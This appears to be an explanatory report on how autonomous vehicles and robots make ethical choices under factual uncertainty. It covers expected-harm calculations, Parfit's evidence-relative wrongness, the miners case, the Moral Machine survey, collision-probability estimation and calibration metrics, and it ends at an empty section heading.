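# Ethical decisions by autonomous systems and their uncertainty about outcomes

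## From sensor reading to moral choice: what has to fit the facts

An autonomous system is a machine that selects its own actions without a person directing each one. Examples include self-driving cars, search-and-rescue robots, home-care robots and military drones. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, borrow a distinction from the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. An automated machine follows fixed rules with no room for deviation, whereas an autonomous one composes and selects among courses of action based on the information it has about the world and itself. Some of those actions can hurt people or fail to help them, and the field of machine ethics tries to build moral considerations into the selection.

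An autonomous system bases its moral choices on an estimate of the facts. As Bonnemains and colleagues describe it, the decision software computes an action from a state of the world that other software has computed from sensor data and messages. If that estimate is wrong, the machine may run someone over even though its principles are sound and its arithmetic is correct. Discussions of the subject often start from cases in which all the facts are known, such as a car with failed brakes that must hit either one person or five, but no real machine has that certainty.

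### Doubt about facts and doubt about morals

Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that make moral decisions hard: factual uncertainty about what is the case or what an action will lead to, and moral uncertainty about which moral principles are correct. In an example from the book *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), Alice has £20 and faces only moral uncertainty. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do if she spent it on bed nets that protect children from malaria, but she does not know whether she is obliged to give it or may spend it on a restaurant meal. A car with a perfect moral theory would still need to find out whether the shape ahead is a child or a bin bag.

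A machine can be uncertain about both the facts and morality, and *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) treats moral uncertainty as a complication added to uncertain outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports that some philosophers would use the same calculation for both, but that requires a common scale for rival moral theories, and whether one exists is disputed. Factual uncertainty causes problems even without moral uncertainty, and it is the kind that better engineering can reduce.

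### Five steps from sensor to action

We can picture the route from the outside world to the action as five steps, each of which uses the output of the previous one.

1. Sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) turn light and echoes into numbers. The output is raw: there is something upright at the edge of the lane.
2. Classification. Software groups the readings into objects and gives each object a probability of being a person, a bicycle, a vehicle or debris. The output is a list of objects with these probabilities attached.
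3. Prediction. For each action open to the machine, software estimates where the objects will go and what might happen. This depends heavily on the class, since people move and bins do not. The output is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability.
4. Harm estimate. Each outcome receives a number for how badly a person would suffer in it.
5. Choice rule. A principle or formula turns the probabilities, the harms and any duties or other reasons into one selected action.

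Real software repeats the whole sequence many times a second, and some systems learn to go from camera image to steering command without a separate harm estimate. Later steps still depend on earlier ones. Lundgren cites the fatal crash of an automated test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in which the system classified a pedestrian as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, and did not place her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the collision.

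Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, come close to writing such a chain down as mathematics. Their toy machine is a care robot in a hospital with three patients in three rooms. A patient can send a request, and the robot either answers it or goes to recharge its battery. The request does not reveal the task behind it, which might be anything from fetching water to a resuscitation. Baum and colleagues withhold the priority on purpose, because patients could otherwise mark every request as urgent to get served first. A state of the world, in this model, is a list of variables such as the time, the robot's position, its energy level and the tasks. The robot knows the values of some variables and has probabilities for the rest, which may depend on the known ones. For each option it computes

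expected utility of the option = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome, given the option and the known facts) × (utility of the outcome)

and takes the option with the highest sum. Baum and colleagues go on to add moral principles as constraints, but the sum already shows how prediction, valuation and choice connect.

The model also leaves out errors of sensing and classification, because it assumes that the variables on the known list are correct. In the model, the robot can never mistake a patient for a chair. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the unknown variables together, which treats them as independent given the known facts. That assumption would fail if, for example, two patients had fallen ill from the same lunch.

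### A car at night

In a simple invented example, a car driving at night detects an object ahead that may be a person. The car can drive on or brake hard. Driving on has a 0.6 chance of causing a serious injury if the object is a person, and harms nobody if it is not. Braking hard prevents that injury but has a 0.005 chance of seriously injuring someone behind, whatever the object is.

Suppose the classifier puts the probability of a person at 2%. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty, ranks options by the probability-weighted sum of what they may lead to. With harm in place of utility, and one serious injury as the unit, lower is better:

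- driving on: 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012
- braking hard: 0.005

So the car should brake, although the object is almost certainly not a person. If the figures are right, driving on would cause 12 serious injuries in a thousand such encounters, and braking would cause 5. The break-even probability, at which both choices would cause the same number of injuries, is somewhere below 2%. If the probability that the object is a person is lower than that, the car should drive on.

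The 0.6 in the example combines a prediction about whether the car would hit the person with an estimate of how bad the impact would be. The example also counts a serious injury to a pedestrian the same as one to a passenger in the following car, which is a moral assumption. Finally, the calculation assumes that the 2% is accurate.

### Chance and ignorance

That 2% can stand for two rather different situations. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A coin toss is the standard case of chance: even the best model of the coin gives only probabilities. Now ask someone who has no Swahili whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail. They may be just as unsure as about the coin, but a dictionary ends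 the matter. (It means head.)

The car's uncertainty about what the dark object is comes mostly from missing information, and a closer look will usually resolve it. Whether a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will step out is closer to chance, at least for the car.

Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the machine and its sensors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of object that overlap on the one feature the system measures. In the overlap, more examples will not tell the classes apart, so the uncertainty looks like chance, but adding a second feature separates them. A dark coat and a dark bush, for instance, may look the same to a camera but quite different to a heat sensor. However, the system then needs more data to learn from. Other writers are more sceptical of the distinction. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that can represent their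 own lack of knowledge, cites recent work that questions whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate cleanly in large models. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares physicists' usage with that of machine-learning researchers, warns that authors use the terms inconsistently.

If the car must either drive on or brake immediately, the expected-harm calculation recommends the same action whatever the source of the doubt, because it uses only the 2%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same with coins. A coin known to be fair and a coin of wholly unknown bias both get a probability of one half once the calculation averages over the possible biases. But a car can often slow down and take another reading, which is worth the delay only if another reading would reduce the doubt. A classifier that outputs only the 2% leaves out the information needed to decide this. Baum and colleagues design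 their framework for uncertainty due to chance and leave uncertainty due to ignorance to future research.

### Three conditions for fitting the world

"Coherence with reality" here means the fit between a machine's moral choices and the world in which it makes them. It has three conditions: the system registers the facts that matter, its probabilities match how often events occur, and its choice rule takes its uncertainty into account. This report introduces the division as a working one, not an established definition. It is useful because a system can meet any two of the conditions and fail the third.

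Lundgren's thought experiment shows why good moral reasoning cannot make up for a fact the system never registers. In it, a machine has a complete and correct moral theory and applies it flawlessly to any description it receives. Three factors, A, B and C, are all that matters morally, but the machine's inputs cover only A and B. If two situations are alike in A and B but call for different actions because they differ in C, the machine receives the same description of both and treats them alike. It can also make the opposite error. Two situations may differ in A and B but be morally equivalent, for example because C makes up the difference, and the machine will treat them differently.

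Lundgren illustrates the scheme with a standard example from the literature on crashes, in which a car must hit either a child or a grandmother. The example assumes, for the sake of argument, that the car ought to spare the grandmother, but that between a child and any other adult it ought to spare the child. A car that can tell children from adults but cannot identify grandmothers will spare the child. That decision is right given the information available to the car, but wrong given the facts. Few people will want to defend these priorities, but the same problem arises in more ordinary cases. For example, two adults may be standing at a kerb, one of them holding a white cane. If the car classifies both only as "adult pedestrian", it will predict that both can see it coming, though the person with the cane may not.

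Lundgren argues that the obvious remedy, having the machine register more, creates moral problems of its own. Being an old woman is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a grandmother, so a car that had to recognise grandmothers would need something like facial recognition linked to a database, and a fleet of such cars would amount to a system of mass surveillance. More inputs also take longer to process, so under a time limit a machine with a richer description of the scene can make a worse decision than one with a poorer description. How much a machine should register is therefore partly an ethical question, which designers answer long before the car is on the road.

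The condition that probabilities fit the facts is easy to confuse with coherence, which is weaker. In philosophy and statistics, "coherence" usually means that a set of beliefs is consistent with itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* includes in this the norm that degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability: none is negative, and they add up to 1 across possibilities that exclude each other and cover every case. A classifier that gives the object in the road a 2% chance of being a person and a 98% chance of being something else satisfies the axioms, and so does one that gives the same object 90% and 10%. The axioms don't determine which of the two is closer to the truth, so a system could satisfy them perfectly while being wrong about every object it classified.

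The weaker notion does not compare beliefs with events. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which he gives a probability of 30% occur in the long run. He then proves that a forecaster whose beliefs are coherent, in the sense of self-consistent, expects to be well calibrated. Dawid understandably regards this as bad news for the theory of coherence. The expectation follows from the consistency of the beliefs regardless of what happens, so it is no evidence that the forecasts are good. Only a record of forecasts and outcomes can supply that evidence, and single cases are not enough. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that misclassified two photographs with confidence of 83% and 88%. These errors do not show that it is poorly calibrated, because a calibrated classifier should be wrong in about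 17 of every 100 predictions it makes with 83% confidence.

Even a calibrated probability is useless unless it can change the action. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) argues that a machine working from explicit moral principles needs some mechanism for handling uncertain outcomes. The simplest rule without one treats the most likely classification as certain. In the night-time case, that classification is "not a person", at 98%, so the car drives on. It would also drive on at a 40% probability of a person, where the expected harm is 0.24 serious injuries, 48 times that of braking. A rule that brakes for any probability above zero fails too. At one chance in a thousand, driving on has an expected harm of 0.0006 serious injuries, while braking exposes the people behind to more than eight times that. A rule can respond to doubt without adding up expected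 harms, for instance by forbidding any action whose chance of killing someone exceeds a set limit.

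## What a machine ought to do when it does not know the facts

A car that brakes whenever the object ahead has a 2% chance of being a person will brake for many bin bags. An onlooker who could see that the object was a bag would say the car should have driven on. The onlooker is judging by the facts, but the car could act only on its evidence. Moral philosophers have separate terms for these two standards.

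### Wrong given the facts, the evidence or the beliefs

In the unpublished manuscript *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) calls an act objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do if they knew all the morally relevant facts. He calls it subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what they have reason to believe at the time. If you have every reason to think that an act will save someone's life, but it kills them, the act was subjectively right and objectively wrong.

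Parfit, a British moral philosopher, later adopted more precise terms in his book *On What Matters* (2011). *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets them out. Each term builds on the ordinary sense of "wrong", which is roughly that one must not do the thing.

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if someone who knew every morally relevant fact would be acting wrongly by doing it.
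- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent's actual beliefs about those facts were true.
- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent believed what the evidence decisively supports, and that those beliefs were true.

The magazine uses the example of a baby with a sweet to show how an act can be judged by a person's beliefs, the evidence or the facts. Someone snatches the sweet for fun, unaware that it contains poison, and so saves the baby's life. The act is wrong given what the snatcher believes, but not wrong given the facts. In another case, a kinder person reads a label warning of poison, fails to draw the obvious conclusion, and lets the baby keep the sweet. That act is right given the person's beliefs, but wrong given both the evidence and the facts.

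A machine's software estimates can stand in for beliefs, and whatever its sensor readings support can stand in for evidence. Suppose a car's heat sensor picks up a warm, upright shape, but the classifier labels it a bin and the car drives into a pedestrian. Driving on was right relative to the car's "beliefs" but wrong relative to its evidence. If the car had no heat sensor and nothing in its readings hinted at a person, driving on would have been wrong only relative to the facts. Better software would prevent the first collision, but preventing the second would require another sensor.

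What a machine ought to do also depends on whose evidence counts. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes between the evidence available and the evidence available to the agent, and for machines the two can differ greatly. A manufacturer may have test results showing that a car's classifier misses people in dark coats, while the car has no access to those results and drives past a row of such people at full speed.

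The Philosophers' Magazine doubts that "wrong" needs so many senses. We could keep one sense and vary what we take as given: wrong given all the facts, wrong given only what she believed, and so on. But the magazine argues that "given only" does not work, because some further fact always matters. For example, whether a promise binds someone depends on whether she made it freely, so there is no answer to what she ought to do given only that she promised. This difficulty seems smaller if evidence includes probabilities, as it does for a machine. Facts that the hospital robot does not know still enter its calculation as probabilities. The difficulty returns for facts that the designers left out of the model.

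### Ten miners and two shafts

An agent in doubt should not always do whatever is most likely to be right in fact. Parfit's manuscript contains a counterexample that has become a standard case in moral philosophy. Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, quotes the version by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, floodwater is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the shaft with the men in it, all ten live. If they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides and one man drowns. The rescuers have no idea which shaft holds the men, so each has a probability of one half.

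| | Saved if the men are in A | Saved if the men are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Hardly anyone disputes that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But wherever the men are, some other act would have saved all ten, so the rescuers know that the act they choose is not in fact the best one. In Parfit's terms, it is subjectively right and "certain to be objectively wrong".

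More generally, if the probability that the men are in shaft A is *p*, blocking A saves 10*p* men on average, which exceeds nine only when *p* is above 0.9. At 80%, blocking neither shaft is still the better choice, because it saves nine men and blocking A saves eight on average. This is true even though blocking A is probably the best act in fact and blocking neither has no chance of being the best, because an act's chance of being the best doesn't reflect how bad the result would be if it weren't. Parfit concludes that an act consequentialist, who judges each act by its results, should choose the act with the greatest expected goodness, a probability-weighted sum like the hospital robot's expected utility.

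Machines can face the same kind of choice. Suppose a self-driving car is coming up fast behind a cyclist who is about to turn, and it cannot tell which way. Passing on the correct side would harm nobody, passing on the other would kill the cyclist, and braking hard would bruise the passenger. Braking never has the best outcome, because the car could always have passed harmlessly on one side. An engineer who graded the car's decisions against a full reconstruction of each event would therefore mark braking as an error every time.

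An engineer could even build the error into the design. Suppose the engineer notices that in every reconstruction the best act was to swerve, sometimes left and sometimes right, and programs the car to swerve. Philosophers discuss a puzzle about the miners that uses the same inference. The rescuers know that they objectively ought to block A or objectively ought to block B. Either act is a case of blocking a shaft, so it seems to follow that they objectively ought to block a shaft, which would be terrible advice. *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) rejects the step from the specific act to the general one. Blocking a shaft might mean blocking the wrong one, which would kill everyone, and nobody objectively ought to do that. The same reply applies to the car, because "swerve" covers both the harmless manoeuvre and the lethal one.

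The miners case is also a problem for Parfit's later definitions. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, points out that the rescuers have no false beliefs. They correctly believe that the men are in one of the two shafts, with even odds. Supposing their beliefs to be true therefore changes nothing, and in the fact-relative sense they still ought to block the shaft with the men in it. So a definition based on what would be wrong if the agent's beliefs were true gives the wrong answer in Parfit's own example. It works when the agent is mistaken, as in overlooking the poison label, but not when the agent is in doubt. Parfit's 1988 wording, which defines what one ought to do by what one has reason to believe, avoids the problem because it does not require the agent to be certain. "Evidence-relative" is best understood in that way for machines, whose evidence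 usually consists of probabilities.

Kiesewetter's main objection is to Parfit's theory of reasons. Parfit holds that only facts give us reasons to act, but also that we can ignore the fact-relative "ought" when deciding what to do. The "ought" that remains for guiding decisions then gives us no reasons of its own, and Kiesewetter asks why anyone should heed it. This is a serious problem for Parfit's theory, but it does not change what the rescuers should do, since Kiesewetter also thinks that the only responsible decision is to save the smaller number for certain.

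### The objectivist reply

The philosopher Frank Jackson published a medical case with the same structure in 1991. A doctor is treating a patient for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot find out which is which. Clearly she should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the others would do more good. Jackson took this as evidence that what a person ought to do depends on probabilities as well as on what would in fact turn out best.

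Objectivists hold that the facts alone settle what we ought to do. They reply that the doctor ought to prescribe the cure, but because she cannot identify it, drug A is the sensible choice and nobody should blame her for prescribing it. Some add that a conscientious person will knowingly commit a small wrong, such as leaving a rash half cured, to avoid risking a grave one. Objectivists can also argue that if the doctor asks a colleague who knows that B is the cure, "What ought I to do?", the helpful answer is "Prescribe B". Their opponents can respond that this answer gives the doctor new evidence, and so a new obligation.

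Andrić argues against objectivism about the miners by considering how we judge the rescuers in hindsight. Suppose that they block shaft A and then discover that the men were there. All ten survive, but it still seems that the rescuers ought not to have taken such a risk. If we still think so once we know all the facts, our judgment cannot be based on the facts alone. Andrić adds that onlookers would rightly blame the rescuers for gambling, and that people deserve blame only for what they ought not to have done. This second argument is weaker, as Andrić partly concedes, because some philosophers deny the link between blame and obligation. An objectivist can condemn the rescuers' recklessness without saying that they were wrong to block shaft A.

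Judgements made in hindsight do not always support Andrić's view. Oedipus killed a man and married a woman while trying, on the best evidence he had, to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother. When he learns who they were, he judges that he acted wrongly, despite his earlier evidence. Andrić leaves the tension between the two cases unresolved. One difference is that the rescuers knew they lacked the facts, while Oedipus had no doubt to act on. A machine can be in either position. The car is in the rescuers' position when its classifier reports even odds, and in Oedipus's when the classifier confidently labels a person as a bin.

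The two sides differ less about how to design a machine than their vocabulary suggests. Both would have the rescuers block neither shaft and the doctor prescribe drug A. Rescuers who don't know where the men are cannot follow the instruction "Block the shaft with the men in it." Designers should therefore aim at what is right relative to the evidence, though this does not excuse them if they are to blame for the evidence being poor. The fact-relative standard is still useful for measuring how much worse the outcome is because of the machine's ignorance. In the mine, the difference is one life, because informed rescuers would save ten men and these rescuers can save nine.

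### Whether the moral question can come first

In what Lundgren calls the standard approach, one first works out what one ought to do in idealised cases, where the facts are certain, and then applies a theory of rational decision-making to uncertain cases. In the table of outcomes, ethics evaluates the result in each cell as if it were certain, and the decision theory uses those evaluations to choose an action. The rival uncertainty approach holds that factual uncertainty changes the moral evaluation itself, so one has to judge an uncertain situation as it stands.

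The dispute came to machine ethics through the trolley problem, a series of thought experiments that the philosopher Philippa Foot began in 1967. In the best-known version, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Writers on self-driving cars replaced the tram with a car that cannot avoid a crash and asked whom it should hit. In 2016 Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected that a real car must work with estimates, whereas the outcomes in the trolley cases are assumed to be certain.

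According to Lundgren, Geoff Keeling gave the standard approach's answer to this objection. Keeling accepted that cars deal in probabilities. His proposal was to settle first what utility is, meaning how good or bad each outcome would be, and then to treat the rest as a problem of decision under risk, which the car solves by maximising expected utility. On this view a trolley case is a way of finding the values, and its certainty is harmless because the probabilities come in later. (Lundgren notes that Keeling seems to take a different view in his later doctoral thesis.)

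The proposal is attractive because once designers have decided how a pedestrian's injury compares with a passenger's, they can use the same values whether the probability of a person ahead is 2% or 40%. The night-time car in the earlier example worked this way, and its decisions were reasonable.

Lundgren thinks the objection from Nyholm and Smids goes further than Keeling allowed. They draw on Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk who firmly defends the uncertainty approach and would test risky options by asking how they would look in hindsight. On this reading, adding probabilities to the calculation is not enough, because exposing a person to risk raises moral questions that do not arise when outcomes are certain. Lundgren asks whether people have a right not to be exposed to risk, even if other considerations may outweigh it, and whether it matters how fairly risks and rewards are distributed.

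A delivery robot may have to choose between two routes. One exposes a thousand people to a one-in-a-million chance of death each, and the other exposes ten people to a one-in-ten-thousand chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 on both, so a rule that minimises expected deaths gives no reason to prefer either. But it may matter that each of the ten bears a hundred times the risk. It may also matter whether they agreed to it, for example as the robot's customers. Idealised versions of the case, in which a known person dies or nobody does, cannot settle these questions because their outcomes are certain.

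A defender of the standard approach can count unfair or unwanted exposure to risk as a harm in itself and give it a negative utility. That may well be the best way to program it. But whoever sets the number has to make a moral judgment about risk by thinking about risky cases. Moral judgment is then no longer separate from the handling of risk, even if the formula keeps the same form.

The theory of rational choice is not morally neutral either. Suppose the rescuers learn that there is a 91% chance the men are in shaft A. Blocking A now saves 9.1 men on average, so a rule that maximises the expected number saved favours blocking it, which means accepting a 9% chance that all ten drown in order to try to save the tenth man. Some people would still block neither shaft. They can accept the value the rule gives to every outcome in the table, including that each life counts the same, and still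 disagree about how much risk to accept. The rule would fit their choice if the tenth life had less value than the others, but they do not think it does. Agreement on all the idealised cases would not end this disagreement about risk.

Absolute prohibitions run into the same difficulty. A rule against killing innocent people is easy to apply when the death is certain, but every car journey carries a small chance of a death. Lundgren notes that such rules usually forbid an act only when the probability of a breach reaches some threshold. Cases in which every probability is 0 or 1 cannot show where that threshold should be.

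Some of Lundgren's other arguments are less convincing. He argues, for example, that how fast a car should drive depends on how reliably it can identify and avoid what is near its path, and that we therefore have to make a moral decision about how much uncertainty is acceptable in each context. The premise is true, but the standard approach can accommodate it. If the car misses more pedestrians in heavy rain, the expected harm of driving fast goes up, and a lower speed becomes the better choice. The acceptable level of uncertainty then follows from the probabilities, the harms and the value of getting there sooner. Lundgren needs the further point about rights and fairness to show that the standard approach leaves something out.

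Lundgren also uses his point about facts a machine never registers to criticise Keeling, whose method seems to depend on knowing the possibilities. If the car has no category for an overturned milk float, it cannot assign one a probability. Lundgren grants that a defender might propose another rational principle for such gaps, but he doubts that anyone could choose it without answering ethical questions, such as when we should accept that a car may fail to identify a pedestrian crossing the street. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the formula settles all the ethical questions. It gives less support to the rival approach, which cannot respond to a missing fact either. A designer could reserve some probability for "something not in the model", based on how often surprises have occurred, though how cautious to be about it would remain partly a question of values.

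Lundgren's remaining objection concerns what he calls the science-fiction presumption, the habit of crediting machines with abilities they do not have. His example is Derek Leben, who supposes that a self-driving car can estimate each person's likelihood of survival in each possible outcome. One might defend this as a way to find the basic principles, which engineers could then approximate. Lundgren replies that we can learn very little from principles for such a machine about what a different machine ought to do, and that those principles may not suit the best technology available. That seems right where the principle depends on the missing ability. A rule that protects the person least likely to survive needs reliable survival estimates. With poor estimates, the car may swerve towards the wrong person, and a cruder rule that simply reduced impact speed might save more lives. The objection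 is weaker against idealisation in general, since a thought experiment about whether more deaths are worse than fewer does not assume that the machine has any special ability.

The claim that ethical questions can be settled before considering uncertainty therefore fails. Lundgren mentions a position between the two approaches but sets it aside for simplicity. On this view, we might settle the idealised cases first and then answer the moral questions about risk separately, without examining every situation in its context. His arguments about rights and fairness do not rule this out. It is also closer to what a designer needs, because a car encounters too many situations for anyone to evaluate each one in advance, and a choice rule has to be general.

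### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of idealised cases is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Twelve of the thirteen scenarios in each session varied the sex, age, fitness, social status, species or number of the potential victims, and one was random. When the researchers stopped collecting answers in 2020, they had about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents worldwide tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, although the strength of these preferences differed between regions.

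In every scenario the respondent knew who was in the road and who would die. Engineers never make such a choice. They select sensors, speeds and software long before any particular crash, and can foresee only some of the situations the car will encounter.

A preference that seems to apply directly may still not determine an action. Suppose a car can veer left, with a 30% chance of killing an adult, or right, with a 20% chance of killing a child. It should go right if both lives count equally, because the expected number of deaths is lower, but left if a child's death counts more than one and a half times as much as an adult's. Most respondents to the survey would spare the child when the outcomes are certain, but the designer also needs to know how strongly they prefer this. The share of people who chose to spare the child doesn't measure that strength, since a large majority might hold the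 preference only slightly.

When Edmond Awad and his co-authors published their survey results in 2018, they conceded that perfect recognition of victims and perfect prediction of deaths were technologically unrealistic, but defended both assumptions as necessary to keep the project manageable. They argued for consulting the public because a solution that ethicists agreed on would achieve little if people rejected it and refused to use the cars. This is a good reason to find out what people object to, but it does not justify building in whatever they prefer. For example, respondents in countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing people of high social status, and a manufacturer would need some other justification for a car designed to favour them.

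Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who conceived the survey, offer a stronger defence of trolley cases by arguing that the stark dilemma represents a statistical one. A car that leaves slightly more room for a lorry on one side leaves less for a cyclist on the other. The difference hardly matters on one journey, but across a whole fleet such settings affect how many cyclists and how many passengers die. This answers the complaint that cars almost never have to choose whom to hit. It doesn't justify assuming that outcomes are certain, because the statistical dilemma consists entirely of small risks to many people, and the survey had no questions about such risks.

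If each object ahead has a 2% chance of being a person, a car that always brakes will stop, on average, for 49 harmless objects for every pedestrian, and each stop puts the people behind at some risk. A survey could ask respondents how many unnecessary stops they would accept for every pedestrian, and whether their answer changes when they are in the following car.

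## Probability estimates and whether they match what happens

The night-time car brakes because its software estimates a 2% chance that an object is a person, and the case for braking depends on that estimate being roughly accurate. A self-driving car has to estimate how likely an object is to be a person, where it is, where it will go, and how likely the car is to hit it.

### Where the numbers come from

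The classifier in such a car is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled examples. For each object, the network computes a raw score for every class, and a function (commonly softmax) turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training raises the number for the right class on the labelled examples, but this does not guarantee that 2 in 100 of the objects given 0.02 for "person" will be people.

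Position estimates are also uncertain. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that output a variance, a measure of spread, alongside each object's position, size and direction. Tracking software, which links detections from one moment to the next, can give more weight to detections with lower variances.

Another network then predicts where each object will go. The one used in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) outputs the most likely path and a two-dimensional normal (Gaussian) distribution around the predicted position at each future moment, so positions farther from the prediction are less probable. *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios* (Wei and Wang, 2024) describes a model that first estimates a driver's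 intention. It assigns probabilities to turning left, going straight and turning right, and to speeding up, slowing down and holding speed. But the stage that optimises the car's path takes only the most probable prediction as input. If another vehicle has a 55% chance of going straight and a 45% chance of turning across the car's path, the possible turn has no effect on the planned path.

A system can also lose the classifier's uncertainty before predicting how an object will move. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compares a predictor that receives all of the classifier's probabilities with one that does not. On recordings of real drives that include those probabilities, the predictor that received them was more accurate and better calibrated. This makes sense, since an object that is 60% likely to be a cyclist and 40% likely to be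 a pedestrian has a wider range of possible paths than an object known to be a cyclist.

### From a predicted path to a collision probability

A collision occurs when the car and another object occupy overlapping space. The calculation is simplest if both are circles, because two circles touch when the distance between their centres is no more than R, the sum of their radii. Tolksdorf, Birkner and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations*, place the car at the origin and give the object's centre a normal distribution with mean position (μx, μy) and standard deviations σx and σy. The collision probability at that moment is the part of the distribution that lies within R of the car:

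P(collision) = ∬ p(x, y) dx dy, over all points where x² + y² ≤ R²

p(x, y) = 1/(2πσxσy) × exp(−½[(x − μx)²/σx² + (y − μy)²/σy²])

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist, and only their sideways distance as it draws level is uncertain. If both are modelled as circles whose radii add up to 1.5 metres, and the predicted distance between their centres is 2.5 metres, the cyclist would have to be at least a metre closer than predicted for a collision. With a standard deviation of half a metre, that is two standard deviations, and the probability is about 2.3%. The probability rises to about 16% if the predicted position stays the same but the standard deviation is one metre. A network that predicts positions well but reports half the true spread would therefore lead to an estimate of 2.3% when the chance of a collision is really about 16%.

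A planner can also draw random positions from the distribution and count how many lie within R. This method, called Monte Carlo sampling, works for any shape but is slow. Tolksdorf and colleagues needed about 56 milliseconds to compute one probability with 10,000 samples, and 0.17 milliseconds with a simplified form of the integral. A planner may have to check thousands of paths in each planning cycle, and sampling would take about 56 seconds to compute a thousand probabilities.

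Circles also make the calculation faster, although cars are long rectangles. One circle around a whole car sticks out far at the sides and produces false alarms, so Tolksdorf and colleagues cover the car with a row of overlapping circles. An object can touch two circles at once, and adding the probabilities for each circle would count that event twice, so they subtract the overlap. Wei and Wang add the probabilities for a vehicle's front, centre and rear but describe no such correction, so their total could be too high and could in principle exceed 1.

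Other shortcuts can underestimate the probability of a collision, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. *MoCCA* (Kern and Birkner, 2026) can do so because it covers only part of each vehicle, using one circle that slides along the centreline to the point nearest the other vehicle. In a test with two cars passing closely and a standard deviation of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) in heading, the error could reach 49.6%. Kern and Birkner derive a safety margin that limits it to 0.3%. For the car sizes in their test, their formula implies a margin of under 4 centimetres when the standard deviation is 0.05 radians, but about 41 metres when it is 0.5. The shortcut is therefore only practical when the car has a good estimate of the other vehicle's heading.

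Even when the integral is computed exactly, a collision probability reflects only the sources of uncertainty included in the model. Geisslinger and colleagues model uncertainty about where other road users will go but leave out errors in detecting and locating them, so a cyclist the detector misses adds nothing to the collision probability.

A risk estimate also depends on who makes it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that overtakes through another vehicle's blind spot. The automated car has a good view and computes a low risk, while the people in the other vehicle have little idea what it will do.

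### Measuring calibration

To check a system's calibration, engineers sort many of its predictions into bins with similar stated confidence. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If the system is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

The expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number:

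expected calibration error = the sum, over all bins, of (share of predictions in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a detector reports 100 objects. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are correct. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of those (60%) are correct. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second is exact. Weighting each bin by its share of the objects gives an error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

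The Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. For the same detector it is

(48 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.198

Another detector could give all 100 objects a confidence of 0.72, the overall share correct. Its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help distinguish good detections from bad ones. Its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.202, because the Brier score also depends on how well a system separates likely cases from unlikely ones.

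### Overconfident networks

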